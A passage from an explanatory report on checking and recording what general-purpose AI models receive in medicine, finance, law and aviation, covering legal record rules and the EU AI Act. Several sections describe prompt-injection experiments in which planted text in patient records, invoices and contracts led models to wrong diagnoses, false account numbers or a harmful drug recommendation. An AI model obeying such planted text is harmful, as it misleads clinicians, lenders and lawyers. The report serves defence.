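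| Finance | Loan applications, invoices, payment references | Whether to lend, or which account to pay |
| Legal discovery | The opponent's emails, contracts and other files | Which documents a lawyer reads |

Data obtained directly from its source can still contain instructions that steer the model. With open banking, anyone who sends a loan applicant £1 can choose the payment reference, and the bank will pass it on to the lender unchanged.

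AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, a report from a 2026 radiology congress, warns that image headers can carry instructions nobody sees when looking at the scan. Since OpenAI and Anthropic drop image metadata, these instructions reach their models only if the hospital's own software copies them into the prompt. That software should copy only the fields it needs and use numbers, dates and codes instead of free text where it can.

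Nobody knows how often this happens in the four fields. The congress report mentions at least 17 research papers with hidden text addressed to AI reviewers. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) found few documented cases in contracts. The evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers planted the text themselves.

### Two experiments with planted text

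In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) used 591 clinical questions from US medical licensing exams. At the end of each patient's record, they added a passage arguing for a wrong answer chosen at random. They wrote eight versions of the passage, using two to give the model an order and six to try to persuade it, for example by citing an invented study or a consensus of specialists.

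The tests covered single models and teams of models that discuss a case, built on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Depending on the system, the attacker's passage changed 22% to 61% of previously correct answers to the answer the attacker chose. Discussion did not reliably help, because every member of the team read the same passage. With Llama, the team did worse than the single model.

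When the researchers showed the models the planted text separately and asked whether the patient's findings supported it, the models rejected it in 84% to 89% of the cases in which they had followed it. This suggests a defence in which software separates findings, such as test results, from judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. A model then checks each judgment against the findings alone, and the software removes any that fail and asks the question again. This cut the attacks' success rate to between 4% and 7%, but attackers who could see each answer and rewrite their text up to five times still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases. The defence also doesn't check the findings themselves, so it would miss a false laboratory value.

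The second experiment, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026), used paperwork closer to aviation and procurement. Five models turned invented documents, including supplier offers, inspection notes and maintenance logs, into structured records. Planted instructions worked in 65.1% of 3,000 trials, and in 57.0% of those where the text was in the source document instead of the prompt. Three small open models raised the average by following the instructions 84% to 90% of the time. A Claude Sonnet model followed them in 10.7% of trials.

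### Limiting what planted text can do

Neelou and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads invoices and schedules payments. An attacker hides an instruction on an invoice to replace the supplier's bank account with the attacker's. Several measures can limit the damage, but each leaves some risk.

The simplest defense is to label every passage with its source. An invoice, for example, reaches the model between tags that mark it as outside material. Labels alone do little to stop attacks. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) reports that marking untrusted text lowered the attack success rate from 11.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 23.2% to 22.1% for DeepSeek V3.1, and made no real difference for Kimi K2.5. Sakib and colleagues found no consistent benefit from putting markers around the patient's record. But ordinary software can also read the labels and enforce rules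 that a model might not follow.

One such rule limits the system's permissions. Brendan Kelly, a doctor at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, told the radiology congress that when an AI agent reads anything, "its permissions should drop to the level of the author of that information". If it reads several documents, the least trusted author sets the limit. A supplier can request a payment but not make one, so an assistant that has read the supplier's invoice could prepare a payment but not send it. Software enforces the limit, so it holds even if the model follows the planted text.

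The permission rule stops harmful actions, but instructions in a document can still lead the model to write a misleading summary, because that requires no permissions. The rule also leaves an assistant that reads outside documents all day with very few permissions, so a person has to approve nearly everything it does and may start approving things without reading them.

A more thorough method uses two models. The first plans the work without seeing the invoice. It might write three steps: get the account number from the invoice, compare it with the number on file for that supplier, and prepare the payment if they match. The second model reads the invoice but has no tools and can only return a number. Text planted in the invoice cannot add a step to the plan, and if it changed the number, the comparison would catch that.

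Neelou and colleagues, who propose a rival framework, object that systems of this kind are slower, cost more to run and require developers to restructure the application. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for payments. The method is harder to use when the next step depends on what the document contains, as it often does with a referral letter.

Software can also restrict the output to fixed fields and reject anything else. This blocks stray text and makes it harder to leak other data, but it doesn't block a false value in the right field, because the attacker's account number has the same format as the supplier's. In Watson and colleagues' trials, the Claude model almost never changed the format or leaked information, but it entered false values in 45% of the trials that tested this attack. GPT-4o did so in all of them. The researchers suggest that a request to correct a value looks like normal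 work. They recommend checking values against other sources, as the invoice plan does with the account number on file.

### Authenticated instructions and signed documents

A deployer can also authenticate its own instructions. Software computes a hash of each approved instruction, preferably with a secret key, and checks it before the model runs. This reveals whether someone changed the instructions on their way to the model.

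As with files, a hash of a message can reveal only changes made after the hash is computed. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated malicious code in a patient's web browser that added hidden text to the patient's message before sending it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. A hash first computed on the hospital's server would still have matched in later checks, because the hidden text was added before the message reached the server.

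A hash of the deployer's instructions doesn't stop the model from following other instructions in a document. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) added keyed hashes to an agent's requests to other software, along with other measures that included source tags and isolation. The average attack success rate fell from 53.7% to 12.4% across 847 scenarios, but the figures don't show how much the hashes contributed.

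Signing the documents themselves helps even less. It stops third parties from adding text unnoticed, but the person who plants instructions is often the document's real author, whose signature is valid. Software can set permissions based on the signer's verified identity. But a trusted doctor may sign a referral letter without noticing what is in the text they pasted into it, which may come from an author the hospital has no reason to trust.

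### When a filter removes evidence

Many deployers put a filter in front of the model to find planted instructions and block the file or delete the passage. Heimann and colleagues at the contract-review company Ivo AI tested eleven such filters, which are small models trained to recognise prompt injection, on 683 commercial contracts and 510 contracts from a public collection.

Four of the filters flagged more than 60% of the commercial contracts, although none contained planted text. Two flagged every contract in the public collection. Another filter flagged no clean contracts but missed nearly all the planted text. Contracts are a hard test because they are full of legitimate instructions, with words like "shall" and "notwithstanding".

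False alarms are more likely on longer contracts because the filters check each contract in pieces, typically 13, and flag the whole contract if any piece is flagged. If a filter wrongly flags 5% of pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag 49% of clean 13-piece contracts.

General-purpose models did much better when the researchers asked them to look for text meant to manipulate a review. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened every piece and Claude Opus 4.8 rechecked whatever Haiku flagged. Together they found 90% of the planted instructions and flagged none of the clean contracts, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone. They were less reliable with text that gives no order and only claims that lawyers have already settled an issue. None of the eleven filters could tell such text apart from ordinary clauses. The study measured only detection, not how often a model reviewing these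 contracts would have obeyed the planted instructions.

A filter that deletes text can also make the evidence incomplete. Sakib and colleagues tested their defence with true notes that supported the right answer. On the hardest set of questions, one system answered correctly 37% of the time without a note and 83% with one. With the defence on, accuracy with the true note fell to 52%, because the checking model removed notes it could not confirm. The loss was largest on questions the model was least able to answer without help, which are the cases where a specialist's opinion is most valuable.

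Rewriting the text has similar drawbacks. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) had a small model neutralise instructions in medical documents before 13 open models read them. The rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 64.1% to 75.0% for one medical model and fell from 53.1% to 42.2% for another. A combination of defences reduced the second model's rate further, to 37.5%, but raised its rate of refusing harmless questions from 16.0% to 33.6%.

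In a lawsuit, the planted text may be important evidence because it suggests somebody tried to mislead the other side. The deployer should therefore keep the original, as with any converted file, and list every passage the filter removed. Software can also run the question through the model with and without the suspicious passage and send the case to a person if the answers differ. Heimann and colleagues prefer alerting a lawyer to blocking a contract automatically, though they warn that frequent false alarms will lead people to ignore the alerts.

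### How well the leading models resist

The strongest models of late 2026 resist planted instructions much better than the models tested in most of these experiments. *FrontierBreach*, a test by the security company PromptArmor, gives AI agents realistic office tasks with attacks hidden in the material.

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
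| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |

The average for the first 21 models tested was 34.9%. A newer or larger model is not always safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs but against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%.

Results for the same model also vary widely between tests. Claude Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios and a failure rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts in another test, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, but PromptArmor's attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI measured 3.77% for instructions hidden in content, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported, and PromptArmor measured 33.3%. PromptArmor sells security services and designs its attacks to succeed, but real attackers design theirs to succeed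 too. *GPT-Red* (2026) says that OpenAI's latest models have "saturated" the commonly used tests, so near-perfect scores on them are weak evidence of safety.

PromptArmor mainly measures whether an agent does something harmful, such as leaking data or damaging files. To find out whether planted text can change a diagnosis or a contract summary, a deployer has to run a separate test on its own kinds of documents.

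An attacker may also get many attempts. If an attacker plants different text in 50 documents, and each attempt independently has a 2.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 70%. *I-HITL* (2026) found no successful attack on any Claude model it tested, but still concluded that relying on a model's resistance is "not a solid foundation for security". For payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, limits enforced by ordinary software are a better foundation because they don't depend on the model detecting the attack.

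## Recording inputs so that a decision can be reconstructed

When an input check misses an error, people may not find out for months. Suppose a bank uses a general-purpose model to summarise loan applications. The bank refuses an applicant in March, and in November she complains to an ombudsman that it counted somebody else's debts. The bank still has her application, but that file doesn't show whether the model received all of it or what else was in the prompt.

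A good record lets an outsider establish exactly what the model received without relying on anyone's memory. In the Shell lawsuit, an outsider could not have done this for the historian Naomi Oreskes's team, because nobody kept a complete record of the team's prompts.

### What to keep

| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Original files, their source and their hashes | Did the bank start with the right documents? |
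| Version and settings of the preprocessing software | How did the software extract, resize or cut them? |
| The exact text and images sent, in order, including the bank's own instructions | What did the bank ask? |
| Retrieved passages, with each document's version and page | Which parts of a long file did the model receive? |
| Model version and settings | Which model answered, and how random were its answers? |
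| Full output, with any errors and the input-token count | What came back, and did everything arrive? |
| The person who acted, what they saw, and when | Who decided, and on what basis? |

Software should copy the text and images from the finished request just before sending it. The provider may still shrink an image or cut a document afterward, so the bank should also save whatever the provider reports about the items the model received. If the provider reports nothing, the bank can at least save a dated copy of the provider's published limits.

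The bank also has to record the specific version of the model, because a general name such as "latest" may refer to one model in March and another in November.

When an employee pastes an application into a public chat app, the bank can't record the request. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026), a law firm's guide for firms that trade securities, describes approved platforms that keep logs as the safer approach for now.

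The bank should keep failed and repeated runs as well. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), guidance for drug manufacturers, prohibits "testing into compliance", which includes testing different samples until one passes. An employee could do much the same by asking a model five times whether a loan is safe and saving only the answer she wants. If the model answers yes 30% of the time, she has an 83% chance of getting at least one yes.

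The entry for the person who acted should give their name and say whether they opened the original documents or read only the model's output. DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in meeting its manufacturing obligations. Anyone investigating such a case would want to know what the employee had read.

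### Why a rerun may give a different answer

If someone complains about a language model's output, running the model again on the saved input may produce a different one. The model generates text one token at a time, and software usually picks each token at random from the likely ones. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

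Answers can still differ at temperature zero because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. In the arithmetic most programs use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and they may add numbers in a different order when they are busier. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

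Bigger changes happen over several months. The provider may retire the model or change how it resizes images, and a search tool may return newer documents. The bank has to store the original output because it may never be able to reproduce it.

Reruns can still be useful evidence. If the bank runs the stored input 20 times and the model recommends refusal 19 times, the original answer was typical. If most of the answers change after the bank removes the disputed debts from the input, the debts probably mattered. Reruns show how the model tends to behave, but they can't establish why it recommended refusal in March. Part of the reason may lie in the training data, which isn't in the bank's record. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, write that language models currently cannot trace their output back to the original data sources.

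### Record rules for drug makers and securities firms

Two US industries have had detailed rules on electronic records for decades. Regulators wrote them before general-purpose AI models existed, but much of what they require carries over to recording an AI system's inputs.

| Rule | Who follows it | Main requirement | Gap when a model is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Companies that keep electronic records under FDA rules, such as drug and device makers | A log of every entry, change and deletion, and signatures tied to the record | No mention of prompts or model versions |
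| ALCOA | Drug makers | Data that is attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate | Principles only, with no list of what to save |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves | Set retention periods, and storage that prevents or logs changes | Unclear whether prompts count as records |

*Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires an *audit trail*, a log that software writes automatically with the date and time of each action. A change must not obscure the earlier entry. Each signature must include the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as "review" or "approval". An organisation using AI could add more specific meanings, such as "read the original file" and "read the summary only".

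Part 11 also requires extra protection, such as encryption, when the people responsible for the records don't control access to the system. A drug maker that sends records to a model on a provider's servers has to decide whether this requirement applies. The regulation covers only records that FDA rules require, which excludes most of a hospital's patient records. The FDA uses discretion in enforcing some of the audit-trail provisions, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs, although other rules may still require the same records.

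Cooley's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Use of Part 11 Electronic Systems* (2024) reports that the audit trail in a clinical trial should link each piece of data to its originator. That would help when a model reads a patient's file with some values from a nurse and others from a wearable device.

ALCOA is an acronym for the five properties in the table. To be attributable, an action must be traceable to one person, so the FDA objects to shared logins that can change data. An organisation has the same problem if all its staff use a model through one shared account, because every request appears to come from the same user.

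Some laboratory instruments produce a file that an analyst can reprocess, and the FDA does not accept a printout in place of that original file. A printout that doesn't show the full result may leave out a contaminant. Similarly, a PDF of a chat usually omits the model settings, the hidden instructions and the attached files.

A draft EU chapter on manufacturing records adds five properties: complete, consistent, enduring, available and traceable. Pharma IT calls the longer list ALCOA++. The chapter was still a draft in April 2026 (Paris, 2026, *European GMP Regulations*).

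Rule 17a-4, listed in the eCFR as *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires a firm to keep its business communications for at least three years and some other records, such as its daily list of trades, for six. Firms once had to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023 they may instead use an audit trail that lets them recreate the original of any record that someone changes or deletes, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023).

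Either kind of storage protects a record only once it exists. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that the audit trail covers the daily record of trades but not each update during the day. A model that read the trade record at 11 a.m. may therefore have received figures that the firm had no duty to preserve, so the firm would need to save its own copy of what it sent the model.

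The rule requires a firm to be able to produce its reports on unusual activity in customer accounts for 18 months. If the firm has changed its computer system and can no longer reproduce a report, it must be able to provide the settings that generated it. A firm that uses an AI model could similarly keep the model's version name, settings, instructions and output in case it loses access to the model.

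Regulators have not settled whether prompts and responses are records under the rule. Duane Morris notes that internal communications were traditionally treated as records and internet searches were not, and a prompt resembles both. Business Law Today's *AI Prompts and Responses* describes a hypothetical compliance officer who uses ChatGPT to draft a procedure, saves neither prompts nor responses, and faces enforcement by FINRA, the industry's self-regulator. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms may want to store prompts and responses and track which model version they used, but does not require it. Saving prompts and responses is safer, because a firm can't recreate them if regulators later decide they are records.

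### Formats for recording provenance

Several standards provide a common way to record where data came from. They cover different things, and converting a file can separate the data from its history.

| Format | What it describes | Status | After a file conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | Steps that produced an item, and who carried them out | W3C standard since 2013 | Survives if someone records the conversion as a new step |
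| C2PA Content Credentials | A media file's origin and edits, with a signature | Published, and built into some cameras and phones | Usually lost, unless the software supports the standard |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | A data set's source, collection, consent and permitted uses | First version published in 2024 | Survives if someone copies the description |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Events in an AI system | Final draft by June 2026 | Depends on what the log includes |

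In the loan case, the applicant's bank statement is what PROV calls an *entity*. Text extraction is an *activity* that uses the statement and generates a second entity, the extracted text. The software that carries out the extraction is the *agent*. The model's summary is a third entity, derived from the text. An ombudsman could follow these links from the summary back to the statement. The bank should also record a hash of each file, because otherwise nothing links the description to the exact data used.

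C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies, designed Content Credentials mainly for photographs, video and audio. The camera or editing software attaches a signed manifest that contains a hash of the file's content and describes its origin and edits. Resaving the file in ordinary software or taking a screenshot usually removes the manifest. A producer can also add an invisible watermark that helps a recipient find the manifest again.

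A Content Credential is only as reliable as the device that signs it. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its signing certificates after a photographer found that one of its cameras would sign an image taken on another device. A deployer's own file conversion may also remove the manifest before the file reaches the model, so the deployer's software has to check the credential before converting the file and save the result.

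The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, wrote its standards to describe whole data sets. A bank that buys a data set on small businesses could use the description to check when the supplier collected the data and whether the licence allows lending decisions. The description wouldn't show which rows the model received for one applicant.

The ISO standard comes closest to a format for recording decisions. It sets requirements and a common structure for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported that the ISO standard reached its final draft in spring 2026 and that a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage. Both are meant to help companies meet the logging duties in the EU AI Act. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists June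 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the ISO standard. A bank adopting the ISO standard should check that its log includes the input or a link to it, since an entry showing only that a file arrived at 10:14 is not enough to reconstruct a decision.

### Linking each claim to its source

The input for one decision may run to hundreds of pages, and an auditor will want to know which page supports each statement in the output. *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes software that looks for this page. The software splits an answer into single claims, so a sentence giving a company's revenue and profit becomes two claims. For each claim, it searches the stored material for passages with matching names or keywords, ranks them and tests whether they support the claim. It checks numbers more strictly, for value, unit and scale. It flags any claim for which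 it finds no support.

In the main test, eight AI agents worked together on investment advice in 840 runs. The software found support for 87.4% of 23,093 claims, leaving an average of about 3.5 unsupported claims per run. When it checked answers to general-knowledge questions against Wikipedia, it found support for 69.6% of 3,082 claims. Saxena and colleagues attribute the lower figure to Wikipedia being a much larger and noisier collection. An unsupported claim may still be true, because the search may have missed the right passage.

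These are early results. A model from Domyn, the researchers' own company, did the judging. The team has not yet checked the model's judgments against those of people or compared the software with simpler methods. In the finance test, the stored material included the agents' own logs, so one agent's mistake could have counted as support for another agent's claim.

The software also searches for evidence after the model has answered, so it can find a passage that supports a claim but can't show whether the model relied on it. With the 400-page contract, it could mark the £2 million liability limit as supported despite the later amendment. Claim links would help an auditor check an answer's claims faster, but they are much less useful for finding omissions.

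### Privacy, legal privilege and storage

A complete input record is a second copy of people's medical, financial or legal information, and a thief who gets into it may find everything in one place. European data protection law allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as they need it. An organisation can respond by keeping hashes of the inputs and deleting the inputs themselves.

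| What the organisation keeps | What it can establish later | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Full input | Exactly what it sent to the model | Why the model gave its answer |
| Hashes only | Whether a file that somebody produces is the one it used | What was in a file that nobody kept |
| Hashes, and a link to the original in an archive | What it used, while the archive still has it | Anything about a file the archive has deleted |

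Hashes alone would not settle the loan complaint. If the applicant produced her bank statement and its hash matched, the ombudsman would know that the bank had used that statement. But if the bank had also sent another person's credit file and then deleted it, the ombudsman could not tell from the remaining hash whose debts were in the file.

Hashing doesn't always hide personal data either. A British bank account number has eight digits, so a laptop can hash all 100 million possibilities in about a minute and find the one that matches. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

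Hashes take up far less space than full inputs. At 2,000 decisions a day, with 5 megabytes of input for each, storing the full inputs takes 10 gigabytes a day. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so storing one for each decision takes 64 kilobytes a day.

| Period | Full inputs | Hashes only |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 10 GB | 64 KB |
| One year | 3.65 TB | 23 MB |
| Six years | 21.9 TB | 140 MB |

Even so, cost is rarely a good reason to keep only hashes. Cloud storage typically costs roughly 2 US cents per gigabyte a month, so storing six years of full inputs would cost about $440 a month, or twice that with a backup copy. The bank should keep the full input for a decision until the decision can no longer be challenged.

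Medical scans are much larger. A chest CT with 300 slices takes up about 157 megabytes before compression, so storing 2,000 a day would take 315 gigabytes. The hospital's archive already holds the originals, so staff need to save only each image's identifier and hash, the version of the conversion software, and a hash of the converted pictures. To reconstruct a decision, they can convert the originals again and compare the hashes. This works only if the archive keeps the scans long enough and the hospital can still run the old software.

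Storage that nobody can erase makes it harder to delete personal data on time. The bank can encrypt each applicant's records with a separate key and destroy that key when the retention period ends, which leaves the data unreadable.

Lawyers also have to protect privilege. A lawyer's prompts may reveal the weaknesses she sees in her client's case, and if the firm stores them among ordinary business records, it may hand them to the other side by mistake. The firm can reduce this risk by storing each client's prompts separately and marking privileged ones when it saves them. It also needs a way to suspend deletion, because a party that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records.

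Sometimes the deployer doesn't control deletion. In May 2025 a US court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered it to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI had to keep new logs until that September. An organisation that promises to delete a client's data after 30 days should therefore find out what its provider keeps, and whether a court could make the provider keep it longer.

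## What current rules require when the system is a general-purpose model

Lawmakers and regulators have drafted newer rules with AI in mind, but as of December 2026 the strictest duties on inputs do not yet apply, and several of the other rules exclude general-purpose models.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act puts most of its requirements on *high-risk* systems. These are systems for the purposes listed in Annex III, and systems that are certain regulated products or parts of them. Four articles matter most for inputs.

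| Article | Who must comply | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system must be able to log events automatically |
| 13 | Provider | The instructions must describe the input data the system needs, where appropriate |
| 15 | Provider | The system must withstand errors and inconsistencies, and attempts by outsiders to change its output |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, make sure that input data under its control is "relevant and sufficiently representative", and keep the logs for at least six months |

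Article 26 comes closest to requiring an input check, but its wording suits a large data set better than a single decision. One loan applicant's file cannot be "representative." The requirement that data be "relevant" is more useful, because a bank that sends the model somebody else's credit file plainly fails it. But if the bank sends the right file with half its pages missing, every page the model receives is relevant, and the bank could argue that it had complied.

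The provider's instructions can fill this gap. If they require a complete credit file of no more than 50 pages, a bank that sends only half the file, or sends 80 pages, has not followed them. A deployer should therefore read the input specification before buying a system, and ask for a more precise one if it requires only that data be "of good quality".

The deployer's duty also covers only data it controls. A bank controls which documents it sends, but not how the provider's software shrinks or cuts them. It has partial control over an applicant's payslip, because it did not write the payslip but can get the figures from the employer instead.

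Article 12 of the Act lists the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. That list includes the input data that led to a match. A log for a credit system might therefore comply without containing the applicant's documents. Article 15 covers inputs designed to make a model go wrong. A hidden instruction in a contract fits that description, although the article does not mention prompt injection by name.

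Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### When the deployer is also the provider

A bank that builds its own credit tool on a general-purpose model may have to meet the duties of both provider and deployer. Under the amended definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider is an organisation that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Putting a system into service includes using it in-house. As provider, the bank would write the instructions it must follow as deployer, so Article 13 would protect its customers less than if another company had specified the inputs.

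The law is less clear if bank staff paste loan applications into a public chat app and ask whether to lend. The app's maker did not intend it for credit decisions. Under Article 25, an organisation becomes a provider if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes the system high-risk. A regulator could argue that a bank made such a change if it encouraged staff to use the app this way. That would be harder to argue if one employee had acted against the bank's policy.

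The company that supplies the underlying model has had separate duties since August 2025. It must tell businesses that build the model into their own systems what kinds and formats of input the model accepts, and the maximum size. This helps developers, but a product's own software may impose a lower limit than the model does. In the example of the 400-page contract, ChatGPT Enterprise's software imposed the 110,000-token limit. A law firm that only uses the app isn't entitled to this documentation.

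### Which uses are high-risk

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for disease on CT scans | Usually | The software is a medical device that an outside body must assess |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Yes | Annex III |
| Judging whether a person is likely to repay a loan | Yes | Annex III |
| Judging whether a company is likely to repay | No | The credit entry covers only people |
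| Detecting financial fraud | No | The credit entry makes an exception for it |
| Finding documents for a party to a lawsuit | No | The entry on justice covers courts and similar bodies |
| Helping a judge research the facts of a case | Yes | Annex III |
| Helping a mechanic diagnose a fault | Probably not | Aviation has a separate route |

Private legal discovery is therefore outside the high-risk rules, even when millions of pounds are at stake. The same review software could become high-risk if a judge used it to work out what happened. The Act treats arbitration and other out-of-court dispute resolution similarly to courts, so an arbitrator's use may count too.

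A system on the Annex III list is also exempt under Article 6 if it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for an assessment, provided that it poses no significant risk. The exemption does not apply if the system *profiles* people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things such as their finances or health. A tool that turns payslips into tables may be exempt, while one that summarises how risky an applicant looks probably is not. But if the payslip tool misplaces a decimal point, it can distort a credit decision as much as a bad scoring formula can.

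Article 2 exempts aviation products from nearly all of the Act, including the four articles on inputs. The EU intends to put equivalent requirements into its aviation rules instead. Even without the exemption, a troubleshooting assistant would probably not be high-risk. The July 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a system meant only for "user assistance" does not perform a safety function. That distinction is debatable in aircraft maintenance, where a wrong suggestion can lead a mechanic to fit the wrong part.

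### New dates for the high-risk duties

Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to National Law Review, the earlier date applies to credit assessment and the later one to medical devices.

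The European Parliament and Council gave late technical standards as one reason for the change. The Commission had proposed linking the start date to the standards being ready, but the final law sets fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. The European version of the logging standard is due in June 2027, which would leave credit companies about six months to adopt it.

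The high-risk rules apply to a system launched before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities, however, have a final deadline for complying. A bank could in principle keep using a credit tool launched in November 2027 for years without meeting Article 26. This may be difficult if the tool uses a general-purpose model, because providers often retire models, and moving to a new one could count as a significant change.

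The medical rules may also change again before they apply. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit the AI Act's requirements on the grounds that product law already gives equal or better protection. Articles 12 to 15 as they read today may therefore not apply in full to every AI device in 2028. The Commission cannot limit Article 26, which sets out the duty of deployers such as hospitals, in this way.

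Until then, the EU's general data protection law (GDPR) covers some input errors, and the AI Act leaves it in place. Organisations must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for the purpose it is used for. These duties apply whatever software processes the data, so a lender that ignored clear signs of a merged credit file could be in breach today. The GDPR does not cover data about aircraft parts or a company's accounts, because those are not personal data.

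### US banks

On 17 April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. *Model risk* is the possibility that a bank will lose money because of decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the quality of a model's inputs, its complexity and its assumptions among the factors that determine how risky it is. Tests of a model may include a critical assessment of its data and inputs, and the same principles apply to data a bank buys from a supplier.

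The amount of checking depends on how much the bank relies on the model and for what. A model that affects a large loan portfolio or helps the bank meet a legal requirement deserves more scrutiny than one that forecasts demand for office space. Banks should also consider what happens when several models share data, because one wrong price feed can then affect all of them.

The new guidance is less specific about inputs than the old. SR 11-7 told banks to keep verifying that the data going into a model was accurate, complete and consistent with the model's purpose. SR 26-2's monitoring section mentions changes in "data relevance" but has no such instruction. Banks that already run these checks have no good reason to stop, since the errors they catch still occur.

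The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. A footnote also excludes generative AI, which writes text or makes images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must use their existing risk management to decide what controls these systems need.

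SR 26-2 still matters when a language model supplies data to a conventional model. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's pay stub and enters the monthly income into a conventional scoring model. It misreads $5,200 as $52,000, and the scoring model approves a loan the applicant can't afford. The guidance doesn't cover the language model, but it does cover the scoring model, which used the wrong income as an input. A bank that took SR 26-2 seriously would therefore compare a sample of the extracted figures with the original pay stubs.

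None of this is compulsory. SR 26-2 states that regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators have promised a public request for information about banks' use of AI, but that would only collect views and would not tell banks how to check what a language model received.

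Other laws still apply to the decision itself. A US lender that refuses a consumer credit must give specific reasons if the consumer asks, whichever software helped make the decision. A lender that doesn't know which documents its model received will find it hard to defend its reasons.

### AI output as evidence in US courts

Proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would cover an AI system's conclusions when a party offers them at trial without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the drafters' example of a malpractice case in which an AI report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis. If a human expert gave the same opinion, Rule 702 would require the party to show that the opinion was based on sufficient facts and a reliable method. It is not clear that Rule 702 applies when there is no expert.

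In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft to close this gap. The party would have to show that the AI's output will help the jury, is based on "sufficient facts or data", and comes from reliable methods that the system applied reliably to the case. The party would normally need an expert to explain how the system works, but in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it would include general-purpose models.

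Under the draft explanatory note, judges should consider whether the inputs were sufficient, but the note's only example is whether the training data represents the relevant population. A judge who followed that example could examine how the developer built the model and never check whether the model received the right patient's scan. The note is more helpful on records, because it mentions what the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A party that had saved the exact input would be much better able to answer those questions.

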